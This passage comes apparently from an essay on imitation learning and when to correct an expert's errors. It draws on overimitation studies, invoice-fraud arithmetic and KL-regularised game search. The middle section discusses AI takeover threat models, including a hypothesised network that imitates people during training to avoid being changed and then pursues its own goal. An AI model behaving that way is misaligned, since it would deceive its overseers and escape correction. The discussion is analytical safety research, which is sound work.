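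Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to rule out the possibility that children copy unnecessary steps because they think copying is the point of the game. An adult first praised children aged three to five for spotting "silly" steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing its lid. The children then watched him open an unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle, and they still copied his unnecessary steps. Many did so again after they heard that the experiment was over and he asked them to check quickly whether a toy was inside. Directly warning another 29 children to leave out anything silly made no significant difference. Children who had never watched the adult seldom touched the useless parts.

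Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be necessary. This usually helps them, because they can't see how most objects work. They didn't copy every detail, though. When the adult turned a cage by an awkward handle, 78% of the children who copied this useless step found an easier way to do it, much as Sammut's autopilots tidied up the movements they copied.

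Other researchers doubt that overimitation is automatic. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) found that children criticised a puppet less often for leaving out useless steps when the context differed from that of the original demonstration. This fits the idea that children see the steps as rules of a particular activity. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe this view, the causal one, and a third in which children copy everything at first and refine it later. Adults overimitate too. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had someone posing as a visitor open it. Most of the adults and children who watched copied all the useless steps, although they didn't know they were in an experiment.

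Why children overimitate is still an open question. In *Methodological concers restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) warn that studies differ too much in their tasks, scoring and instructions to support broad conclusions about its causes. They add that few experiments, if any, use activities like rituals, in which the steps have no visible result but matter to the people who perform them. A designer who removed those steps because they had no visible result would remove the point of the activity.

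*The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture* (Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues, 2011) discusses the idea that people who copy seemingly pointless steps are making a "cultural Pascal's wager". They bet that the step has a hidden purpose, because copying it takes little effort and missing an essential step could do a lot of harm. A designer can put figures on the same bet. Suppose a seemingly pointless step takes 50 cents' worth of a clerk's time per invoice, and leaving it out would cost an average of $20 per invoice if it did have a purpose. The step is then worth keeping if the chance that it has a purpose is above 2.5%.

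The chimpanzees did better than the children when they could see how the box worked, and a firm can often find out how its own procedures work. It can ask people, or skip the step in some cases and compare the results. But a trial can easily miss a rare benefit. If the step prevents one serious loss in every 10,000 invoices, a trial that skips it for 1,000 invoices has a 90% chance of showing no loss.

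### Corrections that apply the wrong standard

Behaviour alone doesn't show which actions are errors, so whoever corrects a copy has to supply a standard, which may be worse than the expert's. Suppose a designer relies on last year's fraud rate for large invoices from new suppliers, one in a thousand, and has the system pay such invoices at once. At that rate, paying the $5,400 invoice has an expected cost of $5.40, while holding it, as the clerk does, costs $60. But if a gang has since begun to target the firm and 2% of these invoices are now fraudulent, paying has an expected cost of $108, and the clerk's habit is the better policy.

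If those are the only two possible rates, paying is better than holding when the designer is at least 47% sure of the lower one. Phoning the supplier costs $15 at either rate, so paying is better than phoning only when the designer is at least 91% sure. Doubt about the standard is therefore a poor reason to go back to copying the clerk. In this case it is a better reason to phone the supplier, which works reasonably well at either rate.

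Even a fairly accurate method of correction can add more errors than it removes, because a good expert is usually right. Suppose 300 of a clerk's 10,000 decisions are errors, and a program fixes 80% of them, or 240. If it also wrongly overturns 3% of her 9,700 good decisions, it adds 291 errors, leaving 51 more than before.

### Corrections that are right but do harm

Sometimes other people have adjusted to the expert's errors. Suppose an estimator always quotes 10% too much and his manager always takes 10% off. A $1,000 job then goes out at $990. If a system replaces the estimator and quotes the correct $1,000, the manager will cut it to $900.

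Correcting several experts in the same way can also make their remaining errors more alike. Three reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, reach the right majority decision 78% of the time. If one corrected system that is right 75% of the time replaces all three, the panel is right only 75% of the time, even though each individual vote is more accurate than before.

The largest possible harm would come from very capable systems. A system that copies people does roughly what people do, while one that pursues a goal may achieve it in ways that no person would consider. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this to the fear that AI could cause human extinction. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would therefore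 be a terrible imitation of a person, and an advanced imitation learner should be a good one. They want regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible, without putting heavy burdens on imitation learners.

The argument applies to systems trained only by imitation, so it applies only partly to most current language models. It is also not a reason to keep the clerk's slips, because a copy that always takes her most likely action still does only what she often does, at least when each decision is considered separately. Correcting her mistakes removes more of the protection, because the system then chooses actions that she would rarely or never have chosen.

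Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a more cautious copy that sometimes asks the demonstrator what to do. It deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the remaining probability to ask. Suppose two models of the clerk are still plausible. One gives "hold" 90% and "pay" 10%, and the other gives them 70% and 30%. The copy takes the lower figure for each action, so it would hold 70% of the time, pay 10% and ask her the other 20%. It asks less often as it learns. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how likely the copy can make an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. This limit would cover most disasters, but not the clerk's everyday errors, which are likely when she is in charge.

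Safety of this kind may limit what the system can achieve. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts that imitation has many of the safety benefits of the approach it proposes, but finds no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the ability of the people imitated. The chess networks that outplayed the people they learned from are a modest exception, since they did so by blundering less. The paper proposes predicting the work of people who might exist under other conditions and be more capable than anyone so far, though even this couldn't go beyond what some conceivable person could do.

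### When exact imitation is impossible

Staying close to the expert is a clear aim only if the copy can do what the expert does. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. He sees the appeal, because a system that never did anything its user wouldn't do could not cause most kinds of catastrophe. Some objections seem manageable to him. For example, if people are bad at controlling a robot by hand, an AI system can help them demonstrate, and the copy can learn from the two together. His main objection is that machines and people have different abilities, so most systems won't be able to match a person exactly.

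He gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and the other 5% of the time the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as she does. It never matches her if it always stacks them slowly, but it matches her 5% of the time if it always knocks them over. By this measure, the robot imitates her best by always failing, even though she nearly always succeeds.

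A standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities can give the same verdict. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the robot's behaviour from hers is

KL(robot ‖ person) = Σ robot(a) · log(robot(a) / person(a)),

where a runs over the possible outcomes. It is infinite if the robot ever does something that she never does, such as stacking slowly. If the robot always fails, it is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. The designer wants slow, successful stacking, but this measure rejects it and keeps only her errors, because they are the one thing the robot can copy perfectly.

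A commenter in *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion, replied that a good learner will pick up everything a person does that it is able to learn. The commenter thought that wanting it to just solve the task instead amounts to wishing for a more capable kind of safe system. The commenter had in mind the reverse divergence, KL(person ‖ robot), which behavioural cloning minimises. That version doesn't favour failure, but it doesn't help here either, because it is infinite for every policy available to the robot, which can't stack the blocks in three seconds.

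Christiano's response is to have the system maximise something. It could pursue the goal that explains the person's behaviour, or choose the actions that a human rater scores highest for reproducing what the person intended. He calls this sensible, but would still like to avoid some of the problems of maximisation. Either way, someone has to decide that taking seven seconds longer doesn't matter and dropping the blocks does, so a designer who hoped to avoid choosing a standard by copying the expert exactly still has to choose one.

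### Whether imitation could produce a planner

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger worries about a copy that imitates people well but not perfectly. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible learner that predicts them well will probably acquire something like a planning process, though probably not exactly the same one. A person may plan only a limited time ahead, or stop caring once the result is good enough. The copy might learn to plan without those limits, and it might then seek power or resources as a means to its ends.

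If Krueger is right, some apparent weaknesses, such as short-sightedness and a willingness to settle for less than the best, are part of what makes people safe to imitate. A copy that lacked these weaknesses but could still plan could be more dangerous than the person. Krueger is unsure how serious the problem is. He notes that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless, and that designers could choose models poorly suited to planning.

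Cohen and Hutter answer that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from perfect ones. Even very thorough people don't take over the world to make sure they finish a task, so the data are strong evidence against any model that predicts they would. A model in which people plan like people in most situations but perfectly in a few would also be needlessly complicated.

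In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger called a similar reply "a very good argument" but wasn't sure it was decisive. He suggested that a neural network might first learn planning as a general explanation of the data, and only later learn to plan as a person does, "warts and all". The network could be dangerous in between. Neither side offers an experiment, although researchers could look for this intermediate stage in small networks.

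Cohen and Hutter also respond to an argument they adapt from Hubinger and colleagues, who were writing about a different kind of training. The argument is that a network might come to contain a planner with its own goal, which would imitate people during training so that training left it unchanged, and pursue its goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that some part of such a network must already work out what a person would do, and that good imitation requires nothing more. The planner's only useful task during training would be to approve that part's answers, which is trivial. Training would therefore tend to gradually remove the planner or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this reply isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

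Another concern in the online discussion was that a copy accurate enough to be safe might have to learn a person's irrelevant quirks and biases, while a system that pursues a goal can ignore whatever doesn't affect that goal. Developers might therefore be able to build a dangerous goal-seeking system before a safe copy. The reply was that a copy has to predict people only in the situations it will face, and that a system trying to take over the world would also need to understand people well.

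The dispute matters very little for a program that can only pay, hold or phone. The argument for staying close to human behaviour gets stronger as a system becomes more capable and freer to act, because the designer can foresee less of what it might do to reach a goal.

### Improving on the expert while staying close

A designer can also give the system a goal and penalise it for departing from what people do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested this in games. The method is *human-regularised search*. It starts from a policy π_human, learned by imitation, and an estimate Q(a) of how good each action is. The system then looks for the policy π that maximises

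Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_human),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the solution is

π(a) ∝ π_human(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

The system therefore starts with the human probabilities and raises those of the better actions. Suppose people choose a wrong action 60% of the time and the right one 40%, and that the wrong action has a value of 0 and the right one a value of 1.

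| λ | Probability of the right action |
|---|---|
| Extremely large | 40%, as in the human record |
| 1 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 97% |

Choosing the most likely action would have been wrong every time here. Q supplies information that the record of people's choices lacks, so the search can correct an error that most people make.

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used a common search method that has a similar penalty, except that the KL divergence is reversed. The method looks ahead from each position but favours moves that are likely under the human policy. The table shows the share of human moves that the programs predicted correctly.

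| Players predicted | Copy alone | With the best search setting | With the weakest pull towards human moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

With some settings, the copy with search won more than 90% of its games against the copy alone and also predicted people's moves better. Maia's developers had found that search made its predictions worse, but Jacob and colleagues used different settings. Prediction improved most for the strongest chess players, probably because they look further ahead and a copy without search misses some of that skill. In such cases, search corrects the copy's errors as well as the expert's. The team didn't test these programs against people.

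They also tried the method in Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances, in a version without messages between players. With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as the plain copy and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than searches with no human penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. In games among eight different programs, it averaged 32.9% of the points, compared with 31.3% for the runner-up and 14.3% for an equal share. Staying close to human play may have helped because a Diplomacy player has to anticipate the others, and several of the other programs had learned from people.

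The formula also gives some protection against errors in Q, because an action that people never take keeps a probability of zero. For rare actions, the penalty limits the damage only if λ is large enough. Suppose people take an action once in a million cases, and Q wrongly gives it a value of 1 and every other action 0. With λ at 0.25, its probability rises to about one in 18,000. With λ at 0.05, it rises to 99.8%. In a game, the rules determine who has won, which limits the errors in Q to some extent, but in an office Q is the designer's standard, which may be wrong.

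*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) instead describes an agent that plans for the worst outcome it considers plausible and can turn to a human mentor. Over time, it asks the mentor less and less often, and its performance approaches or exceeds the mentor's. The paper also argues that the agent would do significantly better than some mentors, which would be its advantage over an imitator, but apart from a toy example, this argument is informal.

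### Showing both answers and asking for approval

A system can also show the copied answer and the corrected one separately. For a large invoice from a new supplier, the system could show a manager that the clerk would hold it, that a phone call is the better choice given the firm's costs, and what fraud rate was used to reach that advice. If the copy is faithful, the manager can see what the correction changes, and a colleague who knows the reason for one of the clerk's strange habits can explain it.

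Reviewing the differences takes people's time. If the two answers differ on 800 of 10,000 invoices and each difference takes two minutes to review, the manager needs about 27 hours. She may also start to accept every correction without reading it. The firm can check for this by mixing in some corrections it knows are wrong. If she accepts 45 of 50, her approval offers little protection against wrong corrections.

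Alternatively, the system could make only the corrections that the expert endorses. It needn't ask about every case. It could show the accounts clerk how often she holds large invoices from new suppliers, what this costs and how many turned out to be fraudulent, and then ask whether she would rather phone. She already suspects that the habit is wasteful, so she would probably agree. The refund clerk might refuse a similar correction to how he handles refunds on Fridays, and explain that a colleague checks them the next morning.

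This suits the shareholder particularly well, since the system changes her votes only in ways she accepts. It works less well when the expert defends a mistake, or agrees to a correction because she has seen the wrong figures. The expert's approval also cannot settle a matter that affects other people's rights. If an assessor at St George's had refused to give up the penalties for race and sex, the school would still have had to remove them.
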